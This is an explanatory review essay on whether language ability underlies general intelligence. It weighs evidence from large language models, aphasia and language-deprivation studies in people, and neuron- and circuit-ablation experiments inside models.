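# What large language models show about whether language ability produces general intelligence

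## The question, and what a language model can be evidence for

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Older language software mostly did the one job it was built for, such as translating sentences or telling favourable reviews from hostile ones. Language models can also summarise documents, suggest diagnoses, draw sensible conclusions about everyday situations and solve mathematical problems, though unevenly. In 2015 hardly anyone expected a text predictor to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, but language models did so in 2025 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language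 Models*).

The surprise has revived an old argument about people. Humans reason about objects, other minds, quantities and causes, and combine what they know of each, far better than any other animal. They are also the only animal with language. One claim is that language was the step that made human intelligence general. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that the history of AI so far supports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1996 speculation that a mind with language may differ so much from a mind without it that we should not call both of them minds. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, draw on neuroscience to conclude nearly the opposite, that language reflects the sophistication of human thinking and did not give rise to it.

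The second claim is that AI has a comparable unlock, a single change after which many abilities improve sharply at about the same time. Neither claim entails the other. Language might have made human intelligence general while AI improves through a long series of unrelated steps, or AI might have an unlock that has little to do with language.

### How a model learns from text

Training starts with a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", a good model puts most of the probability on "dog".

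The training program then looks up the token that came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the token was "dog", a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Nobody labels the verbs in the text or marks which statements are true.

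This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a list of exam questions. Developers usually train it further so that it responds to requests. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Reasoning models get another round of reinforcement learning, which trains them to write out long working before they answer.

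Learning to predict text could give a model more than fluent imitation. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that a model can learn to put "morning" after "Good" from simple counts of which word follows which. Most text is harder to predict. A system that has to predict recipes, scientific findings and accounts of how people feel will do better if it picks up some of the structure of the world that produced them. Keller and Eisenmann compare this with evolution, where the simple objectives of surviving and reproducing led to territorial defence and social bonds. The comparison answers the objection that a simple objective can only produce a simple mechanism, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular model has acquired a sophisticated one.

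### Form, function and general reasoning

Fluency makes such experiments easy to misread, because people are used to inferring thought from speech. To guard against this, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) separate formal from functional competence in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal competence means getting word forms, grammar and word meanings right. A speaker shows it by saying "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", where "are" matches "dogs" even though the singular "bedroom" is nearer. Functional competence means using language to reason, apply knowledge, follow a situation and understand other people. Saying "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" takes grammar too, but the speaker also has to know a rule about bars and apply it to someone's age.

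Mahowald and colleagues cite work in which models handled the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring from it that if the syntax has improved, so have the semantics. Across the models available up to GPT-4, they found near-human grammar in English but patchy reasoning. Lupyan and colleagues reject the distinction between grammar and reasoning as an account of how language models work. They grant that verb agreement and medical diagnosis need different mechanisms, but argue that a model's skill at diagnosis still comes from language, even if it uses separate circuits. Both sides can be right, because Mahowald and colleagues are describing which parts of a model do what, while Lupyan and colleagues are describing where an ability came from.

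Researchers often test for competence with a minimal pair, which is two inputs with a single difference that changes the correct response. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, consists of pairs such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. People score 89%, and one model trained on only about as many words as a child might hear scored 86%.

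Minimal pairs can also test functional competence. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who took a standard story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so forms a false belief about what is inside. He made the bag transparent, which changes the right answer because the person can now see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original but failed many of the altered versions. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the story stated what the change implied, for instance that a person can see into a transparent bag. A minimal pair shows that a model lacks something, but identifying what it lacks takes further tests. In this case, the errors seem to have come partly from gaps in knowledge of the physical world.

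The ability most at issue is domain-general reasoning, which means drawing sensible conclusions across many subjects, such as objects, people, numbers and causes, and combining them in one inference. Rothschild asked GPT-4 what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch short. The model replied that the roll would move down the slope, perhaps until it met an obstacle or fell off the edge. Rothschild requires only ordinary reasoning like this. The inferences must be reasonably good, made regularly over a wide range of subjects, and not just recalled. Fedorenko and colleagues use the term a little more narrowly, for reasoning that abstracts away from any particular subject.

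Rothschild imagines a fluent idiot that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. Such a system would have formal competence and almost nothing else, so mastering a language and reasoning in general cannot be the same thing.

### Four claims about language and thought

One view is that language models cannot be evidence on these matters at all. The commentary *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) calls them useless for linguistics because they need vast amounts of data and a lot of power, while a brain runs on about 20 watts, and because they learn very differently from children.

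Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, accept most of those differences but deny that they settle the matter. They draw a comparison with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved each one until a modest share of its neighbours, say a third, were of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate blocks. Although a real city is very different from a grid of counters, the model undermined the belief that only strong prejudice can produce segregation.

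Suzuki and Sugawara call this a how-possibly explanation, meaning that it shows one way something could come about. A how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism really at work. To explain human language in this second way, a language model would have to take in the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and correspond in its internal structure to the relevant parts of the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara argue that current models fall short of this. But a model can supply a counterexample to the claim that something is impossible or that some ingredient is indispensable.

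The value of evidence from language models depends on which claim about language is in dispute. People often conflate four claims: that language is necessary for general thought, that it is sufficient for general thought, that it helps build the capacity for such thought during development, and that it is the medium in which such thought takes place.

Language models provide little support for the claim that language is necessary for general intelligence. They all have language, so their successes don't show whether a system without it could do as well. The decisive evidence would come from systems trained without language. Rothschild names two results that would refute his claim that only language-trained systems reason generally: such a system continuing videos with a sound grasp of causes, agents and numbers, or learning unfamiliar games as quickly as people do. In 2025 he knew of neither.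 He holds that language reduces the computation needed for general inference enough to make it practical, not that language is necessary. For example, the sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up roughly 200 bits, while a fifteen-second clip of the theft takes up about 12 million. Repeated failures by systems without language would fit this view as well as they fit the stronger claim that language is necessary.

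Language models are more direct evidence on whether language is sufficient for general intelligence, but "language" has two meanings here. If it means linguistic ability, a model with excellent grammar and poor sense is a counterexample. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, came close to being one. Mahowald and colleagues show it completing a sentence about the meaning of life with grammatical prose that has little content. People can show the same pattern. MIT News reports that people with intellectual disabilities do not necessarily have trouble with basic language.

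"Language" can also mean exposure to a great mass of what people have written. In that sense, a model that learned from text alone and reasoned well across subjects would be evidence that language produces general intelligence, and persistent gaps would be evidence against it. *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022) summed up the optimistic version as "all you need is language", and found that people clearly outdid the models of the day, now long out of date, at producing plans and explanations. Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues give more recent summaries in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, the record of a 2025 symposium. Sean Trott reports there that exposure to text gives models some sensitivity to what characters in a story believe, though less than most people have, and Anna Ivanova reports that models have consistent gaps in physical and spatial knowledge.

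The developmental claim is easy to overlook, but it may be the most plausible of the four. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a vocabulary gives each learner thousands of abstractions that few people could invent alone, such as exact number words, and that these then shape thinking that isn't done in words. Machines would provide evidence for this if a network whose training included language did better on a wordless task than a matched network trained without it. If the matched network did equally well, that would count against the claim, at least for that task. Lupyan and colleagues cite one result of roughly this form, in which adding language to the training of image networks brought their visual representations much closer to people's. Mahowald and colleagues otherwise keep language and thought firmly apart, but they also accept that language input can substantially enhance non-linguistic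 abilities, so the two camps are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest.

Evidence on whether language is the medium of reasoning comes from what happens inside a model while it works. The claim would gain support if reasoning broke down whenever an experimenter disturbed the parts that handle words, or stopped the model from writing out its steps. Reasoning steps that occur without words would weaken it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated an internal pattern for Texas and from that reached Austin. It can therefore take an intermediate step without writing it down, but this case doesn't show whether the internal pattern belongs to English or to something more abstract than any one language.

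### Where the comparison with people is weak

Language models are trained on far more language than anyone hears. Suzuki and Sugawara put the training text at up to trillions of tokens, thousands of times a child's input. BabyLM, a competition to train models on realistic amounts of language, has limits of 10 million and 100 million words, which its organisers take to be in the range of what a ten-year-old has heard. If an ability appears only after training on trillions of tokens, we can conclude that the information needed for it is in the text, but not that a child could extract it from the amount of language children hear.

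A more serious difficulty is that people who could already think wrote the text that models learn from. A model that learns about numbers, promises or causes from books receives those ideas ready-made. It could succeed whether language created those ideas or merely recorded them. Rothschild concedes much of this. He calls language models a "possibility proof", and notes that infants and animals deal competently with objects, agents and causes without words. The problem matters most for the claim about a human threshold, since the first speakers had no such text to learn from.

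Most current models learn from more than language. Many of the strongest also take in images, audio or video. Codex was a version of GPT-3 with extra training on computer code, and AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad problems, gained its skill in formal mathematics through specialised reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how much these later stages of training contribute. Mahowald and colleagues stress that functional competence often depends on them. Lupyan and colleagues reply that the extra training is relatively small and works only on top of a sufficiently large base model. Base models trained only on text are therefore the clearest evidence. Companies often disclose too little about their commercial models for outsiders to separate the effects of each stage.

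In the symposium led by Lupyan and colleagues, Trott worries that the same test may measure different things in a person and in a model. A model may have been trained on hundreds of published versions of a false-belief story, while a four-year-old who passes the test has probably not read them. Keller and Eisenmann review the evidence on GPT-4, which matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony in a collection of existing tests of understanding other minds. Critics objected that the tests were probably in its training data. When Chen and colleagues wrote a new set, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task.

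## What people without language can and cannot do

If people think in language, the brain's language areas should be active whenever they think, and people who lose language should lose the ability to think. Fedorenko and colleagues review two decades of brain scans and patient studies and argue that neither prediction has held up for any kind of thinking tested so far.

### Locating the language network

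Researchers find a person's language network by scanning the brain while the person reads or hears sentences, and again during a control task that looks or sounds similar but has no linguistic content. The areas that respond more to language are mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. They respond most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to invented words such as "blunker" and "stowlaf". Researchers take the stronger response to real words than to invented ones as a sign that these areas handle word meanings, and the stronger response to sentences than to word lists as a sign that they combine words.

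The same areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are active when people speak or write. They therefore seem to store knowledge of language itself, not the skills of hearing or pronouncing it. On this account, the two areas best known from textbooks have narrower roles. Broca's area plans the movements of speech, and Wernicke's area perceives its sounds.

Once researchers have mapped the language network, they scan people doing other tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, memory tasks, reading computer code and thinking about other people's beliefs. Unfamiliar problems, mathematics and logic engage a separate set of areas called the multiple demand network, and thinking about other minds engages another set.

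The language network did respond when people judged pictures of events, though less than it did to sentences describing the same events. Yet people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, performed as well as healthy people on a similar wordless task. An area can therefore be active during a task that people can do without it, so the argument relies heavily on patient studies.

### Arithmetic and false beliefs in people with aphasia

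In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties who had lost most of their grammar after extensive left-hemisphere damage. In one test, the men heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one with the roles reversed. They got 49, 32 and 38 out of 100 sentences right, which is no better than guessing.

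Subtraction also depends on which item plays which role, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but have different answers. The three men, none of whom could put together a new clause, got 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 such problems right. They also solved most of a set of 64 sums in which brackets changed the order of calculation, and only 7 of their 52 errors came from ignoring the brackets and calculating from left to right. When asked to keep producing larger numbers without reaching the next whole number, one man wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, then began adding decimal places again.

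This is strong evidence that adults can calculate without grammar, but weaker evidence that they can do so without words, because each man could still match at least 60 of 66 spoken words to pictures. But two of them had trouble with number words, and all three handled digits perfectly, so they were probably not calculating in words.

The three people may also have been unusual. One had been a university professor with advanced mathematical training, and *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) notes that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulties with numbers. Three cases are enough to refute the claim that calculation is impossible without grammar, but they don't show whether people who lose grammar can usually still calculate.

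Other patients can still work out what someone else believes. *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes PH, whose grammar was severely impaired. He made almost no mistakes on tests of recognizing when someone holds a false belief, or on a wordless test of what one person believes about another person's belief.

Fedorenko and colleagues contrast these cases with people who reason poorly but whose language is largely intact, including some people with Down syndrome, Williams syndrome or acquired brain damage.

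The claim that language is for communication rests on a different kind of evidence. Languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Fedorenko and colleagues measure this by adding up the distances between related words. For "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the total is 13. With two word orders that are rare among the world's languages, it rises to 20 or 22. Ambiguity is also consistent with the claim, because it lets speakers reuse short words and leave listeners to work out the meaning from context. These findings suggest that communication shaped language, but language can still have other uses.

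### Patients who reason badly

Thought without language seems less capable when larger groups of patients are tested. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) gave a card-sorting test to 81 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes. The person has to work out whether to sort by colour, shape or number while the examiner says only "correct" or "incorrect" and changes the rule without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six sorts, compared with 4.4 for those without it. All seven patients in the two groups with the most severe comprehension problems completed one sort or none.

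In a second test, patients arranged pictures to tell a story. Those with aphasia scored 35%, and other stroke patients scored 61%. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports reasoning in particular, because the two groups did not differ significantly at spotting what was missing from a picture. But the scores on that test were 49% and 69%, a gap nearly as wide, so the results of the two tests differ less than the conclusion suggests. The groups did perform about equally well at matching faces.

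The case studies conflict with Baldo's results partly because the two teams mean different things by severe aphasia. Varley's patients had lost grammar but still understood many single words. Baldo's most severely affected patients could not produce meaningful language and did very badly at matching single words to pictures. Many of Baldo's patients who had mainly lost grammar reasoned well. The two teams agree that adults can reason without much grammar, but disagree about what happens when they lose meaningful language too. Baldo and colleagues suspect that such patients also lose inner speech, the silent self-talk that helps people keep track of a problem, but they call this speculation.

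Results also depend on the task. Baldo and colleagues point out that PH, who did well on false-belief tests, was greatly impaired on tests that included card sorting. It is therefore risky to combine different patients' successes and conclude that thought as a whole survives without language.

A stroke that damages language areas can also damage neighbouring brain areas that have little to do with language. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues separated the effects by estimating how much of the damage in each of 80 patients fell within the language network and how much fell within the multiple demand network. Damage to the multiple demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language network predicted difficulty in producing words, but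 not a loss of fluid intelligence.

This could explain why many people with aphasia reason badly, but it doesn't fit all of Baldo's evidence. An earlier study by the same group linked failures on puzzles about relations to damage in a part of the left temporal lobe that is critical for language. Baldo and colleagues accept that separate but overlapping networks might explain their results. They claim only that language helps with difficult reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it.

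### Blocking inner speech

Experiments on healthy people avoid the problem of damage to neighbouring brain areas. Participants repeat irrelevant words or syllables while solving a wordless problem, which makes it hard for them to talk to themselves. Baldo and colleagues report that this disrupts reasoning much more than tapping a rhythm does. Lupyan and colleagues report that verbal interference also makes it harder to learn rules or attend to a single property, such as colour. Some people with aphasia have a similar difficulty, for instance in seeing that cherries and bricks are alike because both are red.

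Fedorenko and colleagues reply that such effects cannot be clearly traced to the language network, because repeating syllables occupies the areas that plan speech, which are separate from that network. The effects are also limited. In one experiment cited by Baldo and colleagues, people who had to repeat speech became worse at judging another person's beliefs but still did better than chance. In another, inner speech helped European Americans with wordless reasoning but could hinder East Asian Americans on some tasks. Talking to oneself seems to be a useful habit, but not one that all reasoning depends on.

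### Growing up without language

Adults with aphasia learned to reason while they had language, so their abilities after a stroke cannot show whether language helped build those abilities. Children born deaf with no access to a sign language are better evidence. Lupyan and colleagues report that these children struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. One study they cite tested adults who had grown up with homesign, a system of gestures that a deaf person develops without a conventional sign language. These adults had not come to understand false beliefs just by watching other people interact.

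Adults with aphasia usually do well on false-belief tests. Lupyan and colleagues infer that language matters most while people are first learning about other minds, since we find out what others think largely by being told.

Baldo and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with severe hearing loss and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but very little grammar. She was average or better at jigsaws and at copying patterns with blocks, but consistently failed to arrange pictures in a sensible order. She solved every item in a set of visual puzzles that only required completing a pattern, and 20% of those that required working out a relation. She had also never been to school. Baldo and colleagues doubt that this explains her results, because it should have lowered all her scores. But schooling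 may help more with abstract puzzles than with jigsaws, and a single case is not enough to separate the effects of lacking language from those of lacking schooling.

Fedorenko and colleagues agree that growing up without language does harm. They stress that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and follow chains of cause and effect, though some of these abilities develop late. This is compatible with the difficulties that Lupyan and colleagues report, because people can acquire an ability without language but do so more slowly or less fully.

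Language may help people learn about numbers even if adults can later calculate without it. Lupyan and colleagues cite evidence that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society where others count. Varley's three patients could calculate, although two had trouble with number words, but all three had learned arithmetic before they lost language. Number words may help people learn to represent exact quantities, after which digits are enough. Fedorenko and colleagues would add that digits are symbols but not language, and that working with them does not engage the language network. If so, learners may need a set of symbols for exact quantities, and number words are only one such set.

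### Whether separate areas rule out a role for language

Lupyan and colleagues argue that even if language and thought use separate brain areas, this doesn't show that thought developed independently of language. As people become expert in a language, the processing of its sounds and grammar becomes specialised and separates from other thinking. That thinking may still depend on concepts learned through words. Similarly, someone may learn chess from a book and later play without using any of the brain areas involved in reading.

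Fedorenko and colleagues have evidence against one version of this idea. Scans show that by about age four, children's language network is already distinct from their reasoning areas, so they don't seem to reason with their language areas. But a four-year-old has already heard several years of speech, and Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the network changes between six months and three years. The finding is also consistent with children learning concepts from language and storing them elsewhere in the brain.

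Studies of language deprivation bear on that possibility more directly, but a child without language misses conversation, explanations and often schooling, as well as words and grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute the harm to lost information about the world, while Lupyan and colleagues attribute much of language's benefit to the ready-made abstractions in its vocabulary. Existing studies cannot easily separate these explanations, because children usually get both the information and the abstractions from the same conversations.

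Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects the assumption that language has a purpose. He compares language to art and argues that it creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself, as well as expressing them. His argument draws on aesthetics and the minimalist program in linguistics, not on studies of patients. This view is consistent with the aphasia studies only if a mechanism for building thoughts survives when speech, comprehension and grammatical judgement fail. Varley and colleagues allow for such a mechanism. Mathematics and language might share a mechanism for structure that the men could still use with digits but no longer with words. If so, the shared mechanism is more general than language.

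### The dispute over Riley's essay

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, whom Futurism describes as the founder of Cognitive Resonance, applied this neuroscience to AI in an essay for The Verge. His central premise, quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, is that "human thinking is largely independent of human language". He argued that because chatbots are models of language, there is little reason to expect better ones to match human intelligence. He added that a person who loses language can still think, but a language model without language has nothing left.

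It is reasonable to believe that adults can think without language. That would mean language isn't necessary for human thought, but it wouldn't show whether learning from language is enough for a machine to think.

*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply published on Substack, argues that Riley mistook separate brain areas for separate information. Even if language only reflects thought, as Fedorenko and colleagues hold, a reflection preserves some of the structure of what it reflects. A written proof records reasoning that may have taken place outside its author's language network, and a model trained on many proofs could learn from them how to reason. Researchers can disable a model's language neurons to investigate whether it reasons with the same parts that handle grammar.

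Riley could have given more weight to people who speak well but reason poorly, since they show that a chatbot's good prose is weak evidence that it can think. But their difficulty with reasoning may come from damage or differences in the brain networks that support it, rather than from a limit on what language can teach, so a learner built differently might learn more from the same sentences.

The reply proves less than it claims, too, because text may contain traces of reasoning that a given model fails to pick up. Riley also points to tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people find hard to put into words. According to the reply, a reader could infer what riding involves from a sufficiently detailed description, but someone who worked this out might still be unable to ride.

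In a follow-up post, Riley made the narrower claim that adding more linguistic data won't be enough to produce the all-knowing machines some people expect. He may be right, but studies of aphasia can't show whether he is. The evidence has to come from how models trained on text do on problems that fluent prose alone can't solve.

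## Disabling the language neurons of a model

A language model that completes "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "86 + 15 =" with "101" may use the same mechanism for both or a different one for each. In 2024, Mahowald and colleagues predicted that models able to use language as people do would need separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence, as the brain has. Engineers could build in the separation, for example by connecting a language model to a calculator or a planner, or it could emerge during training. Mahowald and colleagues called the idea speculative and granted that a system without such a separation could in theory behave the same way.

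Whether reasoning depends on language is easier to test in a model than in a person. A stroke damages whatever tissue it reaches, but a researcher can alter a few thousand chosen neurons in a model and leave the rest alone. A neuron in a model is a unit in one of its layers that outputs a number, called its activation, for every token the model reads. If a model reasons with the neurons that handle grammar, altering those neurons should damage its reasoning too.

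### Finding the neurons that decide a sum

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran this test on six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four domains. Eight tasks tested language, such as forming the plural of an invented word. Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

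The four domains correspond to four brain networks that neuroscientists have described. The match is partly a guess, because researchers haven't checked many of these tasks against brain activity. For instance, Mahowald and colleagues had assigned physical reasoning to the multiple demand network, while Han and colleagues assign it to its own network.

Every task consists of minimal pairs. In one addition task, the model is given "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", so the right answer changes from 101 to 102. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference. They ran the model on both sums and recorded every neuron's activation. They then measured how much more likely the model was to answer 101 than 102, and calculated each neuron's gradient, which is how much that measure would shift if the neuron's activation rose slightly. A neuron's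 score is the difference between its two activations multiplied by its gradient.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.9 for the first sum and 0.2 for the second, and a small rise in its activation increases the preference for 101 by twice as much. Its score is (0.9 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.4. A neuron that responds equally to any addition problem scores zero because its activation is the same for both sums. A neuron that responds differently to 15 and 16 but has no influence on the answer also scores zero.

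A more direct method would be to swap in each neuron's activation from the other sum, one neuron at a time, and see what the model answers. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each, which is too many to test individually. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps at once by assuming that the effect of a change is proportional to its size.

For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 460 neurons in the first case and about 120 in the second. Two random lists of 2,000 from a model with two million neurons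 would share only about two, so even tasks in different domains share more neurons than expected by chance.

Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the middle and later layers, but only language neurons also appeared in the early ones. Han and colleagues suggest that the model first processes the language and then passes the result to whichever neurons do the reasoning.

### Altering the neurons

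The scores only estimate how important each neuron is, so Han and colleagues next used ablation, altering the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, to test whether the neurons for verb agreement matter for addition, they would give the model "86 + 15 =" but set those neurons to the activations they have for "86 + 16 =". If the model needs those neurons to add, its answer should shift from 101 towards 102.

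Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. Altering the language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks from other domains. The neurons for formal reasoning were less selective, with losses of 32.0 points within the domain and 3.0 outside it. The evidence for social reasoning was weaker, because the difference between its losses of 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it was not statistically significant.

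These losses are larger than those from switching the neurons off, because the substituted activations push the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero in one of the models, the loss on language tasks was 8.5 points instead of 19.6, and the loss on formal reasoning was 6.2 instead of 32.9. Losses in other domains stayed below one point. The separation between domains therefore remains when the neurons are only switched off, but the model also keeps most of each ability, so each must depend on many more neurons than the top 0.1%.

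Those other neurons are less specialised. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons for each task, the overlap was 14.1% between tasks in the same domain and 10.2% between tasks in different domains. Larger sets overlap more anyway, but altering this larger set in one model also lowered scores by 16.6 points in other domains, compared with 43.0 points in the same domain. A specialised core seems to sit within a much larger set of neurons that different kinds of task share.

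Han and colleagues also asked one model to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons off, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. With its physical-reasoning neurons off, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This result resembles the contrast between people with aphasia who reason well and people who speak fluently but reason poorly, though it is only one example from one model.

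### The GPT-2 control

The four domains also differ in vocabulary. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. A model might use different neurons for them because their topics differ, even if it did no reasoning.

To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It got both versions right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning pairs because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its language neurons were distinct from its reasoning neurons, but the neurons for the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from one another. They conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can do the tasks.

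The control shows that the test materials don't produce the pattern by themselves. It is weaker evidence about what produces the pattern in the larger models, because if GPT-2 hardly distinguishes two versions of a problem, attribution patching can find little. A better comparison would be a model that understands the sentences as well as the large models do but reasons badly about them. Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were in meaning, and tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than that similarity predicted, though it accounted for some of the grouping.

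### Circuits that can do each other's work

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found a less clear division. They studied five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights on ten tasks, five formal and five functional. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital, keeping track of which box holds an apple, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

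For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task almost on its own. A circuit is a set of connections between blocks of neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. To test a circuit for verb agreement, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the activity on every connection outside the circuit with the activity produced by "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gives "are" a much higher probability than "is", the circuit is enough for the task. They scored circuits on a scale where 0% is the model's performance when all the activity is replaced and 100% is its normal performance, and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

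This standard differs from the one Han and colleagues used. A neuron can matter to a task without being able to do much of it, whereas a circuit has to be able to do the task on its own.

If models had a single language network like the brain's, the circuits for different formal tasks should share many connections. Hanna and colleagues found a median overlap of only 15% between two formal circuits, compared with 11% between a formal and a functional one. They therefore found no single circuit for formal language. Posing every problem in words does not fully explain the small overlap between formal and functional circuits, because a circuit for sums written in symbols overlapped with the formal circuits to a similar degree. Many of the shared connections ran between blocks of neurons, at every depth of the model.

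The division was easier to see when Hanna and colleagues ran the circuit for one task on another. Formal circuits achieved a median of 11% of normal performance on other formal tasks, and functional circuits achieved 14% on other functional tasks. When circuits of one type were run on tasks of the other type, the medians were 1% and 5%, depending on the direction. All these figures are low, but when they grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, the five formal tasks formed their own group. The grouping was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

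The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, while performance depends much more on some connections than on others. Two circuits may share few connections, but those few may include some that strongly affect performance.

The number of neurons examined helps to explain why the two studies differ. Han and colleagues got their sharpest separation by looking only at the most important 0.1% of neurons. With the top 5%, their overlaps of 14.1% and 10.2% are close to the 15% and 11% that Hanna and colleagues found, although Hanna's team counted connections rather than neurons. The choice of tasks matters as well. Three of the eight language tasks in Han's study test whether a word such as "this" or "these" matches the noun after it, and very similar tasks tend to use the same parts of a model. For example, Hanna and colleagues found an overlap of 43% between naming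 a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to. The models in the two studies also differ in size and training, and larger models may be more specialised. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same models and tasks.

### Why activity is a poor guide

An earlier method, borrowed from brain scanning, looks for units that are more active during one kind of task than another. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used it in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They gave models sentences and lists of non-words, much as neuroscientists do to find the human language network, and selected the units whose activations differed most between the two. Setting those units to zero made the models worse at language tasks. Han and colleagues report that the results were mixed when AlKhamissi's team extended the method to reasoning.

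Hanna and colleagues doubt the result for language too. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer, so they are likely to show large differences between almost any two kinds of input. Just rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. The study may therefore have disabled units that the whole model depends on, rather than a language network.

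Two members of the original team then helped to test the method on other abilities in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which examined 11 language models and 5 models that also take in images. To find units for understanding other minds, the researchers compared activity during stories about false beliefs and stories about misleading photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared activity during hard and easy sums. They then set the top 1% of units to zero.

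This did no significantly greater damage than disabling randomly chosen units. On a set of mathematics problems, disabling the least active units did the most harm. Disabling the units selected for mathematics also hurt performance on false-belief tests more than disabling the units selected for those tests. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their stories and sums were too narrow, and that they may have needed to look at activity inside each layer instead of only at its output. Whatever the reason, a unit can be very active during a task without contributing to the answer. Likewise, the language areas that respond to pictures of events in brain scans may not help people understand those pictures.

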